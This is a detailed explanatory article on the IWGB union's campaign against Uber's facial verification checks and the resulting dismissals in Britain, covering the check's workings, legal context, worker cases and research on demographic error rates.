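# The IWGB campaign against Uber's facial recognition identity checks and automated dismissals

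## How did Uber's identity check work, and how could it end someone's work?

Real-Time ID Check is a security feature in the app that Uber's drivers and couriers use to get work. The app occasionally asks them for a selfie, and either Microsoft software or a human reviewer compares it with their account photo. Uber introduced the feature in the UK in 2020. In October 2021 the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) called a 24-hour boycott of Uber, protested outside the company's London headquarters and backed a tribunal claim by a driver who had lost his account. The union said that people of colour were losing their work because the check wrongly rejected them.

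The IWGB was founded in 2013 and organises people in insecure jobs, including cleaners, couriers and foster carers. Another union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), ran its own campaign and backed its own claims over the same check. Its founders included James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, former Uber drivers who had earlier belonged to the IWGB. Uber recognised neither union. It had signed an agreement with a third, the GMB, in May 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber faces legal action over 'racist' facial verification system*.

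Uber runs two services in Britain. Ride drivers carry passengers and need a private hire licence, which Transport for London (TfL) issues in London. Uber Eats couriers deliver food and need no licence from TfL. A courier who failed a check could therefore lose their account, and a ride driver could lose their licence as well.

### Why Uber introduced the check

Uber had used the selfie check in other markets since 2016, and brought it to Britain because of trouble over its own licence. On 25 November 2019 TfL refused to let Uber keep operating in London. One reason given in TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) was a flaw in Uber's systems that let unauthorised drivers put their own photos on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers as though they were the booked driver. Uber appealed. According to the judgment of Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020), 24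 people had used other drivers' accounts fraudulently between August 2018 and January 2019, for 14,788 trips.

Uber's regional manager, Jamie Heywood, responded to the refusal by promising a "new facial matching process", according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Uber to appeal London license loss decision*. A selfie check alone would not have caught the fraud TfL had complained of, because the impostor's face would have matched the impostor's stored photo. The check helps against that fraud only if Uber also controls the stored picture, and Uber said at the launch that it had compared each driver's profile picture with the driver's licence. A selfie can catch the simpler case in which one person lends an account to another.

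The unions and TfL disagree about how far the regulator pushed Uber to adopt the check. In March 2021 the ADCU and two campaign groups wrote to the mayor of London that TfL had pressed Uber to adopt the technology under threat of losing its licence. They called the check disproportionate because, they said, TfL's own evidence showed only 21 drivers sharing access out of 90,000 analysed, through a flaw that Uber had since fixed. Computer Weekly's *TfL under fire for relying on Uber facial-verification data in licensing decisions* (2021) quotes that letter and the witness statement of TfL's licensing director, Helen Chapman, for the September 2020 appeal. Chapman called the check "a step in the right direction" but thought it was too new for her to comment meaningfully on its effectiveness.

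The court gave Uber its licence back on 28 September 2020, for 18 months. One condition was that Uber keep "appropriate systems, processes and procedures" to confirm that the person using the app was a licensed driver. The condition does not mention faces, and TfL later said facial recognition was never a condition of the licence. The judge's reasons do not discuss the selfie check either. Still, Uber announced the technology when it lost the licence and introduced it while the appeal was pending, so it was under pressure to adopt it.

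Sources give three different starting dates for the check. Uber (2020) announced on 30 April that it had begun rolling out the check to all UK drivers that day. Uber dates the courier version to August 2020, and published its notice to couriers on the 25th of that month. When the ADCU announced its legal action in October 2021, it wrote that Uber had used the system since March 2020. That date may come from Uber's data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out the privacy risks of a new system, which TfL received that March. The rest of the evidence fits a start in April for drivers and August for couriers.

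### What the software compares

Facial verification checks whether two photos show the same person. The person being checked knows about it and supplies the picture. This differs from the kind of facial recognition in which a camera scans a crowd and software searches a watch list for each face.

Two Uber engineers and a product manager described the method in a post on the company's engineering blog, Uber (2017). The software first looks for a face in the selfie. If it finds one, it extracts features such as the position of the eyes and the shape of the face, and compares them with those from the stored photo to produce a confidence score. Scores at or above a threshold chosen by Uber count as a match, and lower scores count as a mismatch.

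The software can wrongly accept a stranger, which is called a false match, or wrongly reject the account's real owner, which is called a false non-match. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs with *s* ≥ *t*, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs with *s* < *t*. Raising *t* lets fewer strangers through but rejects more real owners, and lowering it does the reverse. Changing the threshold alone therefore can't reduce both error rates, but better software or better photos can.

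To assess this trade-off, the engineers plotted the share of genuine pairs accepted against the share of false pairs accepted over a range of thresholds for several companies' products. They picked Microsoft's Face API as the most accurate. They also worked on the photos. A white screen lit the driver's face better at night than a black one, and if a photo failed to match while the driver was wearing glasses, the app prompted the driver to take them off and try again. The post does not give the threshold Uber used, and without that figure nobody outside the company can tell how it balanced the passenger's risk against the driver's.

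The post reports that "well over 99%" of drivers had passed and that most mismatches came from unclear profile photos, which means that most of the people the software flagged were not impostors. This is to be expected when impostors are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 selfies in 10,000 come from someone other than the account holder, and that the software catches 9 of those 10 but wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. It will then flag about 109 selfies, and about 100 of them will show the right person. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check again but weak proof of fraud, and much depends on who does the second check.

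### From a failed selfie to a closed account

The most detailed description of that next stage concerns couriers, and it comes from Uber's defence to a discrimination claim by Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier whom the ADCU supported. Employment Judge Frazer summarised it in a July 2022 judgment of the Employment Tribunals. As Uber pleaded it, the process ran like this:

1. The app asks for a selfie, and the courier chooses whether a computer or a human being will review it.
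2. If the courier chooses the computer and the computer finds no match, the selfie goes to a team of three human reviewers.
3. If the courier chooses human review from the start, three specialists look at the selfie. Uber logs a "verification failure" when two or more of them think it shows someone other than the person in the profile photo, or think the courier has photographed an existing picture.
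4. After a first failure Uber contacts the courier and asks whether a substitute was working. If the courier has one, Uber assumes that the substitute took the selfie and records no failure. If the courier registers a substitute only after a first failure, a note stays on file, but Uber treats the next failure as a first one again.
5. Any later failure, however long after the first, leads to deactivation, unless the courier wins an appeal. The courier can ask Uber's Incident Response Team for a review.

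This was Uber's own account of its rules. Frazer was deciding only whether the claim could go forward, and made no finding that Uber followed the process. Frazer also noted that the tribunal had seen no written policies or procedures.

Uber Eats lets couriers send a substitute to make a delivery, so a different face in a selfie may be legitimate. Uber told couriers in *Identity verification* (2020) that if the selfie did not look like the profile photo, it would assume a new substitute was at work and ask for that person's details within 24 hours. This gave couriers who had lent out their accounts a lenient way back to work, but it did not help those whom the reviewers had failed to recognise, because they had no substitute to name.

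Couriers faced the check so often that even a low error rate could trigger the rule on second failures. Manjang went through it 43 times in less than eight months. If each check carried an independent 1% chance of a wrongly recorded failure, a courier with 43 checks would have about a 35% chance of at least one such failure and a 7% chance of two or more. The 1% is again invented, and the true figure may well have been far lower because three people reviewed each mismatch. The failures would also not be independent, because someone with a dark or outdated profile photo is likely to fail repeatedly for the same reason. The errors would therefore be concentrated among a few people.

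The process began in largely the same way for ride drivers. Uber's April 2020 notice offered them the same choice between software and a human reviewer. In March 2021, Uber told TechCrunch, in an article the ADCU republished, that a selfie the software could not match went to a panel of three people, and to a second panel if the first could not agree. Uber said publicly that at least two human reviews came before any decision to remove a driver.

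The consequences were harsher for drivers. Uber suspended a driver's account immediately after a failed check, pending further inquiries. Drivers had no substitute stage, because a private hire licence belongs to one named person and Uber meant the check to keep everyone else off the account. It is less clear whether drivers were also formally allowed one failure. Uber messaged one driver, Imran Javaid Raja, about a failure "for a second time", which suggests a similar allowance.

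Farrar told TechCrunch that Uber would suspend drivers, promise that a specialist team would be in touch, and permanently deactivate them about a week later without anyone having spoken to them. Farrar also doubted that reviewers would often overrule the software, given the risk to Uber of another licensing failure and how easily it could replace a driver.

### From a closed account to a revoked licence

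When Uber dismissed a driver in London, it had to notify TfL. Computer Weekly understood that TfL should then assess whether the driver was still fit to hold a licence, and that it would normally write to the driver first and invite a reply. Drivers could usually keep working during an appeal. For suspected identity fraud, however, TfL's stated policy was to revoke the licence as soon as it was notified. The driver could then appeal only to a magistrates' court and could not work in the meantime. Without a licence, the driver also could not work for Uber's competitors in London.

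Hills (2021), in *Uber drivers claim they were fired after company's identification software failed*, reported Raja's case for ITV News after seeing copies of Uber's messages. On 2 October 2020 Uber told Raja that it had been unable to verify his identity for a second time and was ending the partnership. Raja insisted this was a mistake. Uber reported the dismissal to TfL, which wrote on 21 October that it no longer considered him "fit and proper" and revoked his licence with immediate effect. About a month after the dismissal, Uber finished a review, decided to take no further action and reopened his account. Raja still could not drive without his licence, which TfL took another two months to restore, so his family went without his income for three months. Uber and TfL both apologised in statements to ITV.

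Uber blamed the mistake on "human error". It told TechCrunch that in one of the cases the ADCU had raised, staff had twice failed to see that a bearded man in a selfie was the clean-shaven man in the stored photo. TechCrunch did not name the man, but the detail fits Raja's case. If it was Raja, human review failed on a problem Uber had foreseen, since its notice to couriers five weeks earlier had given growing a beard as an example of a change to report. Uber's explanation also does not establish what the software did. Reviewers would have seen Raja's selfie either because the software had rejected it or because he had asked for human review, and neither report shows which happened.

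Uber did not admit a mistake in every disputed case. Hills also interviewed Abdul Kadir Ali, who lost his account and licence after a check in December 2020. Uber said Ali had broken its rules by submitting a photo of a photo, while Ali maintained that the system had made a mistake.

Failing a check on Uber Eats could also end a driver's private hire work. Computer Weekly described a driver who failed the check while delivering for Uber Eats, which did not require a TfL licence. Uber closed both of his accounts, and TfL revoked his private hire licence. In July 2021, a magistrates' court ordered TfL to give it back.

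### What rights a deactivated driver had

On 19 February 2021, between Raja's dismissal and the IWGB's boycott, the UK Supreme Court decided *Uber v Aslam*, a case that Aslam and Farrar had begun years before. The court unanimously rejected Uber's argument that its drivers were independent contractors. It held that they were "workers", a status in UK law between employee and self-employed, and were therefore entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Their working time began when they logged on in their licensed area, ready to accept trips.

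Worker status also meant in practice that discrimination law covered the drivers. The Equality Act 2010 protects anyone with a contract to do work personally, and courts interpret that definition much as they interpret the definition of a worker. A driver could therefore argue before an employment tribunal that the identity check put people of his race at a disadvantage.

The ruling did not give drivers protection from unfair dismissal. Only employees have that protection, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether drivers were also employees. If managers twice misread a photograph and dismissed someone as a result, an employee with enough service could ask a tribunal whether the employer had acted reasonably, but a worker could not. A driver who wanted an employment tribunal to examine a deactivation, however careless, needed some other legal ground, and race discrimination was the obvious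 one.

Couriers were in an even weaker legal position. *Uber v Aslam* concerned ride drivers, and the legal definition of a worker depends on doing the work personally, whereas Uber Eats let couriers send someone else. When Manjang's claim came to a hearing in May 2022, the tribunal had not yet decided his employment status.

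## What did the IWGB allege and demand, and how did Uber respond?

The IWGB was already fighting dismissals by app companies when it took up the identity check. TaxiPoint's *Over 60 MPs now backing campaign* describes #ClappedAndScrapped, a campaign in which the union's courier branch accused Uber and Deliveroo of dismissing key workers without evidence. In November 2020 the Labour MP Ian Byrne tabled a House of Commons motion, *Dismissals of app-based courier and private hire driver workers* (2020). The 72 MPs who signed it called for a hearing before any dismissal and an appeal with union representation. The motion lists customer complaints, traffic delays and technical faults as causes of the dismissals, and does not mention face checks.

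### The couriers' complaints

The face check drew wider attention in early March 2021, when Wired reported complaints from 14 Uber Eats couriers. According to HR Grapevine's *Couriers claim 'racist' company tech cost them employment* (2021), some said Uber had threatened to dismiss them after a failed selfie, and others said it had frozen or permanently closed their accounts. Uber had accused them of passing work to other people. The couriers replied that they earned too little to subcontract, according to Biometric Update's *Uber workers allege flawed face biometrics prompted their firing*. One had shaved off his beard for a job interview. Uber told him his selfie did not match and gave him 24 hours to name his replacement, though he had none.

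The IWGB took up several such cases. Abiodun Ogunyemi, a father of three in Manchester, had made 4,993 deliveries for Uber Eats. He told Big Issue, in *'Cold and callous'*, that the software began rejecting him around October 2020, after his hair and beard had grown during lockdown. Human reviewers passed him each time until March 2021. Uber Eats then asked whether anyone else was using his account. Ogunyemi said no, but suggested adding his wife, who had her own Uber account. The company suspended him the next day. It later explained that it had taken the mismatched photo as a sign of account sharing.

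Ogunyemi appealed and lost. After the IWGB sent evidence on his behalf, Uber told him in September that it had reactivated his account and that a member of staff had rejected his photo through "human error". TIME's *Uber Drivers Say a 'Racist' Algorithm Is Putting Them Out of Work* (2021) reports that when he tried to log in, the app asked for another selfie, which Uber also rejected, and he remained locked out. His case supports the union's complaint that the check could shut out a genuine account holder, but it is weaker evidence against the software alone because Uber said a person had wrongly rejected his photo.

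In The Independent's *Uber sued over ‘racist’ facial recognition algorithm that locks out workers*, Obinna Uzoeghelu, a courier in London, described three months of unanswered emails after he lost his account, while his wife was heavily pregnant. He learned that he had lost it for failing a face check only when the IWGB intervened. The union got the decision overturned, but by then he had found work with another delivery company.

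### The driver in the test case

The IWGB chose a Black ride driver for its tribunal claim. He had worked through Uber since 2016 and remained anonymous. According to his complaint, quoted in VICE's *Uber Is Being Sued Over Its ‘Racist’ Facial Recognition Algorithm*, he submitted a selfie in April 2021, and Uber replied that he had failed to verify his identity and would have to wait 24 hours. After he sent a second photo, Uber told him on 14 April that it had deactivated his account. Uber referred to a "thorough investigation" and said the matter was "not subject to further review".

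In June he went to Uber's London head office. According to the complaint, an employee there agreed that the selfie matched the profile picture on file but could do nothing about the decision. The only account of the conversation is the driver's, and the employee worked at the front desk rather than on the team that reviewed photos.

It is also unclear what part human reviewers played before Uber closed the account. The driver alleged in the complaint that he "was never offered a human facial recognition check". Huck's *Inside the fight against Uber’s ‘racist‘ facial recognition tech* almost certainly describes the same man, under the name Hasan, and reports that he had chosen automated review over human review. Both accounts could be true if he chose the software at the start and nobody offered him a human check after it rejected him. But under the process Uber described, every mismatch went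 to human reviewers, whether or not the driver asked. Either reviewers also rejected his selfies, or Uber did not follow its own procedure. The mention of an investigation makes the first explanation more likely but does not prove it.

### The letter, the strike and the boycott

Nader Awaad, an Uber driver who chaired the IWGB's United Private Hire Drivers branch, wrote to Uber a few weeks before the strike to propose talks. He told VICE that he had meant the letter as an olive branch and had received no reply.

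On 6 October 2021 the branch called a 24-hour strike and asked passengers to boycott the app. Drivers gathered at 11am at Aldgate Tower, which housed Uber's London headquarters. TIME put the crowd at around 80 drivers and supporters, some with placards reading "Scrap the racist algorithm". Reporters did not count the drivers who stayed logged out that day, so the effect on Uber's service is unknown.

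The strike began a joint campaign with Black Lives Matter UK. John McDonnell, a former shadow chancellor, and Apsana Begum, the Labour MP for Poplar and Limehouse, spoke at the protest. Begum then walked with drivers to deliver a letter asking Uber for a meeting. She told Huck that they met a line of police officers and that nobody came down to take the letter.

Dennot Nyack, a member of GMB, the union that Uber recognised, and a former representative of its professional drivers, endorsed the protest in *If your face doesn’t fit…*, a column in the trade magazine *Professional Driver*. Nyack had written to one of the large private hire companies on behalf of more than a hundred dismissed drivers to ask what the drivers had done wrong, and had received no answers.

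### How many people had lost work?

The IWGB linked at least 35 dismissals to the check. Bateman reported in *Uber's 'racist' facial recognition software is firing Black and Asian drivers* that the union had verified that number among its members since the start of the pandemic. The Guardian's *Ex-Uber driver takes legal action over ‘racist’ face-recognition software* (2021) counts 35 drivers besides the claimant, or 36 in total. TIME described them only as incidents that drivers had reported to the union. The press coverage does not explain how the union verified them.

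Awaad gave a higher number, saying he knew more than a hundred drivers who had trouble with the check. That number could include drivers who failed once and were working again the next day.

The IWGB also said it had represented over 200 drivers and couriers in the past year after Uber terminated them. This figure covers terminations on all grounds, including customer complaints. George Ibekwe, who spoke for the campaign, had lost his account over a passenger's complaint in 2017, before the check existed in Britain. Big Issue, however, described the 200 as people who had contacted the union about sackings by app companies in general.

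Campaigners sometimes did not distinguish verified cases from possible ones. A Black Lives Matter UK spokesperson, quoted in Big Issue's *Striking Uber drivers demand end to ‘racist’ facial recognition software*, said the algorithm had led to "hundreds of unfair dismissals". The union had verified about 35 cases and warned that hundreds or even thousands more people might be affected.

A list of dismissals also cannot show racial bias by itself. Laura Wormington, an IWGB organiser, acknowledged this problem when Norris interviewed her for *Unions Warn of Pattern of Algorithm Racism Impacts Uber Eats Drivers* (2022). She said most of the union's cases involved people who were not white, but so did most app work. According to a TfL survey, about nine in ten private hire drivers in London came from ethnic minorities. If 35 people were wrongly dismissed at random from such a workforce, 31 or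 32 of them would still be people of colour. The union therefore needed other evidence for its claim that the check was five times more likely to make darker-skinned workers lose their jobs, and it relied on research into Microsoft's software.

### What the union wanted

The campaign's first demand was that Uber drop the facial recognition algorithm. The IWGB told Huck that its legal case could force Uber to replace the whole system with a less intrusive alternative, so the union may not have opposed every form of identity check. It also wanted Uber to reinstate all the drivers and couriers it had unfairly dismissed, whatever the reason given, and to adopt the fair terminations process that the 72 MPs had backed. In effect, the union was asking Uber to voluntarily give them some of the protection that the law gives only to employees.

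Brave New Europe's *Uber strike and court action over “racist” facial recognition software* also lists the strikers' pay demands, which were a higher rate per mile, a 15% cap on Uber's commission, openness about what customers were charged, an end to fixed-rate trips and a 50% surcharge on out-of-area trips. Rema Diallo, a driver in the branch, complained that Uber still paid drivers only from pick-up to drop-off, despite the Supreme Court's ruling on working time.

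### Uber's reply

Uber told The Guardian that it "strongly refutes the completely unfounded claims" and was committed to fighting racism. It also defended the check.

One of Uber's arguments was that the check protected everyone who used the app by making sure the right driver was behind the wheel. Passengers had a real interest in such a check after TfL had found account fraud, but this argument did not address the complaint that the check also rejected legitimate drivers.

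Uber also pointed out that drivers who distrusted the software could choose human review instead. But when it launched the check in April 2020, Uber presented the choice as a way to respect drivers' privacy. Its notice gave drivers no reason to think that choosing the software might put their accounts at greater risk.

Uber mainly answered the charge of automated dismissal by pointing to what it called "robust human review". It repeated its assurance of at least two human reviews and, according to Carey in *Union files claim against Uber over alleged racial bias*, maintained that no one could lose an account "based on the technology alone". If so, the union was wrong to suggest that an algorithm was dismissing people by itself. The software could still have done harm, since its errors would affect which of the drivers who chose it were sent to human review. Uber also admitted to Ogunyemi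 that the reviewers made mistakes. In its statements, Uber gave no figures on how often reviewers overruled the software or on failures by ethnicity, which might have settled part of the argument.

Finally, Uber said that anyone it removed could appeal, according to *Unions accuse Uber of racist software to remove drivers via face recognition*. But it had told the test-case driver that there would be no further review, and Ogunyemi that its decision was "final and unchangeable". Ogunyemi did manage to appeal, so some procedure existed, but a driver who believed Uber's message would not have looked for it.

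### What became of the demands

Uber kept the check, and in November 2022 the IWGB was still alleging a pattern of discrimination, this time over Umar Sadique, an Uber Eats courier whom Uber had locked out for three months. Sadique told Norris that he had uploaded a photo saved on his phone, which Uber had forbidden in its notice to couriers. He had also grown a beard since his profile picture was taken. Either could explain why he failed the check, even if the software had no racial bias. His experience afterwards fits the union's complaint about process better. He took his passport and driving licence to an appointment at Uber Eats' Manchester office, and said that nobody there looked at them. Uber now cited at least three human reviews instead of two, but it may only have been describing the panels of three it already used.

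By 2025 the government was pressing for more face checks. Labour MPs had backed the 2021 strike, but on 30 June 2025 Labour ministers met Uber Eats, Deliveroo and Just Eat about account holders who let people without the right to work in Britain use their accounts. The companies agreed to step up facial verification within 90 days. According to *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working* (2025), Uber Eats and Deliveroo would increase the "quantity and sophistication" of their checks, and Just Eat would check daily instead of monthly. The announcement does not mention couriers whom the checks wrongly reject, or any right of appeal. Later that year the Home Office said the companies had strengthened their identity checks, according to Catering Today.

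The IWGB does not appear to have issued a formal response to the extra checks. Smythe (2025), in *‘I Live in Constant Fear’*, interviewed couriers that summer, including an asylum seeker who rented another rider's Deliveroo account for £120 a week. Some couriers with the right to work complained that undocumented workers held down pay. A couriers' union may therefore find it harder to oppose the checks than in 2021, when the argument was about account holders whom Uber had failed to recognise.

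There is less evidence for 2026. The check is likely still running, at least for couriers, given the 2025 agreement and the 2020 courier notice that is still on Uber's website. But the notice's age makes it poor evidence that Microsoft still supplies the software or that the review process is unchanged.

Uber reinstated workers only in individual cases, and sometimes too late, as with Uzoeghelu. Manjang, the courier whose claim the ADCU supported, got his account back and later received a settlement. There is no sign that Uber reinstated the dismissed workers as a group or adopted the hearings and union-backed appeals that the IWGB wanted. Begum tabled a new motion in November 2021, but only 23 MPs signed it (UK Parliament, 2021). The motion mentioned the tribunal claim but called for action on the Supreme Court ruling and on TfL's English-language rule for drivers.

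The IWGB also did not gain the bargaining role that Awaad had sought in the letter. Uber Eats still called the GMB its "union partner" in a statement recorded by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

*Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, September 2026) reported that Worker Info Exchange International had sued Uber in Amsterdam over pay on behalf of drivers in seven countries, including the UK. The organisation alleges that Uber's pay-setting system has cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021.

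## Did the check fail more often for people with darker skin?

The IWGB took its fivefold figure from research on Microsoft's software and had no failure records from Uber. The researchers had tested how well the software told men from women, a different task from deciding whether two photos show the same person. Tests of other companies' face-matching software make it plausible that Uber's check wrongly rejected darker-skinned people more often, but they don't show how large the gap was.

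### Where "five times" came from

The claim of a fivefold difference by skin colour circulated in three versions. According to VICE, the tribunal complaint cited a 2019 MIT study to claim that Microsoft's Face API was five times more likely to make an error when identifying a darker-skinned person. Carey reported the union's allegation that the check was five times more likely to cause a darker-skinned worker's termination. The Independent wrote that the algorithm was five times less likely to recognise darker-skinned drivers.

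The Independent's version can't be literally true. If the software recognised 99% of light-skinned drivers and only a fifth of that share of darker-skinned drivers, it would have rejected about 80% of the latter at every check. A fivefold gap in errors is possible, but it would not necessarily produce a fivefold gap in dismissals, because Uber's reviewers and its rule on second failures also affected who was dismissed.

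The MIT study is almost certainly *Actionable Auditing* (2019) by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which The Guardian linked to when it wrote about recognition errors. It repeated an experiment from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called the three darkest types "darker". In April and May 2017 they used each product to classify the faces as male or female and counted the errors. Raji and Buolamwini tested updated versions of the products on the same portraits in August 2018.

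Microsoft's error rates in the two tests were:

| Group | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 1.52% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.33% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 0.34% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 0.89% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 0.15% |

Neither experiment compared two photos of the same person, and Buolamwini and Gebru left facial verification to future work. Some of the press coverage did not distinguish between guessing a person's gender and verifying their identity. *Uber Faces Legal Action Over 'Racist' Facial Recognition Software* (Shewan Stevens, 2021) gave 20.8%, 6% and 0% as failure rates for software similar to Uber's, and Huck reported that one in five darker-skinned women and one in 20 darker-skinned men "fail the algorithm". Those were the shares of people whose gender Microsoft's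 software had guessed wrongly in 2017. A man the software mistakes for a woman could still pass an identity check if his selfie resembles his stored photo closely enough.

The 20.8% figure is also for a group that includes few London drivers, since 98% of the city's private hire drivers in 2017 were men. For darker-skinned men, the 2017 result depended heavily on the photos. Microsoft's software made no errors on men in the South African portraits, which had the most consistent poses, though it misjudged 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them. All its errors on darker-skinned men came from the other countries' portraits, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting.

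The union's "five times" may come from the 2018 column. An error rate of 0.89% is about six times 0.15%, or about five times more. The software misjudged about five of the darker-skinned politicians and one of the lighter-skinned ones. VICE's account of the complaint does not include the calculation, so this is a guess. If it is right, the union's figure is based on about six misjudged faces. Software that was equally accurate for both groups would still produce a split at least that uneven against darker-skinned people about 8% of the time.

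Uber also could not rely much on Microsoft's improvement at guessing gender as evidence of how well Microsoft's software matched faces. *Saving Face* (2020), a later study of how researchers audit such products, found that Microsoft's and Amazon's gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly embarrassed both companies. Companies may fix the task that outsiders measure and leave larger gaps elsewhere.

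### What happened when researchers tested face matching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested one-to-one matching, the task Uber used. In December 2019, its researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published results for 189 algorithms. In the one-to-one tests, many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

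The ADCU cited this result in its own legal action as evidence that people of colour were more likely to be "misidentified". But false matches let impostors through, so a high rate of them among Black and Asian people would have made the check less secure for passengers. It would not have caused a genuine driver to lose his account.

The drivers' complaint concerns false non-matches, for which NIST found much smaller gaps between groups, usually less than threefold. Which groups had higher rates also varied with the type of photo. With American police mugshots, Black and white people had the lowest false non-match rates, while Asian and Native American people had higher ones. With photos taken at border crossings, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. NIST attributed the reversal to image quality, since police take mugshots under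 standard conditions and border photos are often poor.

A driver's selfie, taken in a parked car in whatever light there is, is probably more like the border photos. This gives the unions' case some support, but only for a gap smaller than fivefold. NIST also found that the most accurate algorithms made few false non-matches for anyone, so even a threefold gap could be only a fraction of a percentage point.

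The size of the gap also depends on the threshold Uber chose. NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, not a customer's settings. It has continued to publish results for both kinds of error, but the newer results are for newer algorithms, so they can't establish how the version Uber used in 2020 and 2021 performed on its drivers' selfies.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in 2018 that some uses of facial recognition raised the risk of biased and even unlawful decisions, as Bateman recounted. In a 2019 interview with ITV News, quoted by Huck, Smith said the technology "doesn't work as well for people of colour" and was more likely to fail to identify them. This is the closest Microsoft came to conceding the unions' point, because drivers could lose their accounts if the check failed to identify them. But Smith was talking about the technology as a whole and gave no error rates.

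By March 2021 Microsoft was more reassuring. A spokesperson quoted in the ADCU's *Uber under pressure over facial recognition checks for drivers* said the company was working to improve Face API, especially its accuracy across demographic groups, and gave customers tools to assess fairness in their own systems. So Uber had a public warning from its supplier and some means of testing for the problem.

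### Can human reviewers be biased too?

Uber's main defence was that people checked the software's mismatches. But people also make more mistakes with faces from ethnic groups other than their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In a 2001 review, Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined three decades of experiments on memory for faces. Participants were 1.4 times as likely to correctly recognise a face they had seen before if it belonged to their own group, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it belonged to another group.

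Uber's reviewers had both photos in front of them, so they did not have to remember a face. The effect also occurs in that kind of task. Ahmed Megreya, David White and Mike Burton (2011) asked British and Egyptian volunteers to match photos shown at the same time, and both groups did worse with faces from the other country.

Experience may not make reviewers much more accurate. White and colleagues (2014) tested Australian passport officers, who compare faces for a living, and found that they accepted 14% of photos that showed someone other than the person in front of them. The officers did no better than students on a comparable test. The 14% figure is a rate of false matches, so it doesn't show how often Uber's reviewers rejected genuine workers. The study does give a reason to doubt that reviewers are accurate just because they are called "experts".

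The other-race effect depends on the reviewer's own race. White reviewers would be expected to do worse with Black and Asian faces, while Indian reviewers might do worse with white and Black ones. Uber's public statements did not describe the reviewers' backgrounds, so it is uncertain which groups any human bias would disadvantage. A panel of three reduces random mistakes, but it helps less when all three see the same dark photo or have the same difficulty with a group of faces.

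### How a gap in errors could grow

Uber's rule on second failures could turn a moderate difference between groups into a large one. Suppose, with invented rates, that the software wrongly rejects a lighter-skinned courier in 0.5% of checks and a darker-skinned courier in 2.5%. Each courier faces 43 checks, as Manjang did, and loses the account after two failures. If the checks are independent and nobody reviews the results, the chance of losing the account is

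1 − (1 − *p*)^43 − 43*p*(1 − *p*)^42,

where *p* is the error rate. This subtracts the chances of having no failures and exactly one failure from 1. It gives about 2% for the lighter-skinned courier and 29% for the darker-skinned one, so a fivefold gap in errors becomes a roughly fifteenfold gap in lost accounts. The gap grows because a courier needs two errors. When errors are rare, the chance of two is roughly proportional to *p*², and five squared is 25. The ratio here stays below 25 because 2.5% is high enough for many couriers to fail more than twice, and they can lose the account only once.

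If reviewers then see every mismatch and wrongly uphold one in ten, whatever the courier's skin colour, both error rates fall by nine-tenths. In another version, they wrongly uphold one in ten mismatches for lighter-skinned couriers and one in five for darker-skinned ones.

| | Lighter-skinned couriers who lose accounts | Darker-skinned couriers who lose accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2.0% | 29% | 15 |
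| Equally accurate review | 0.022% | 0.53% | 24 |
| Less accurate review for darker skin | 0.022% | 2.0% | about 90 |

Even mediocre review prevents most of the wrongful dismissals in this example, which supports Uber's emphasis on it. But the disparity remains. When reviewers are equally accurate for everyone, the ratio between groups rises, because errors become so rare that the squaring applies almost in full. Review can therefore make wrongful dismissals much less common while nearly all of those that remain still affect one group.

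The opposite extreme from independent checks is software that always rejects the same people because of their stored photos, 0.5% of one group and 2.5% of the other. All of these people would fail twice and, without review, the second group would lose accounts at five times the rate of the first. With repeated checks, the real gap probably lies between these extremes. It also depends on how many workers chose the software, since those who chose human review faced only the reviewers' errors.

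### Why the ethnicity of dismissed workers isn't enough

We could look at who lost their accounts instead of using this modelling, but we would need to know the workforce's exact make-up. Even a fair check would mostly reject people of colour if they made up most of the workforce.

Published figures for the share of people of colour in the workforce range from about three-quarters to 95%. The IWGB told Huck that 95% of Uber's London workers were people of colour. Two years earlier, while fighting the extension of London's congestion charge to minicabs, the union had used 94%. Insurance Journal's *London’s Uber Drivers Sue City’s Mayor for ‘Discriminatory’ New Levy* (2019) applied that figure to Uber drivers, but Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal hears challenge to introduction of congestion charge* applied it to minicab drivers in general.

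Much of the disagreement comes from who is counted as a minority. TfL's *Taxi drivers demographics* lists 117,857 private hire drivers in February 2017, of whom 38,077 declined to give their ethnicity and 7,097 were White British. Counting everyone else as a minority, including those who declined, gives the union's 94%, though the union may have reached it another way. Leaving out those who declined gives 91%, or about nine in ten. This group includes 13,251 drivers recorded as "White Other", which covers people from elsewhere in Europe. If no white drivers are counted as a minority, the share falls to 73%. Bateman found a similar figure, "over three-quarters", in a TfL survey from December 2020 by counting Black, Asian and mixed-race drivers among those who answered.

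The figure of about three-quarters is the most suitable for a claim about darker skin, although ethnicity is only a rough guide to skin colour. TfL's numbers don't cover Uber's drivers separately, and they exclude couriers.

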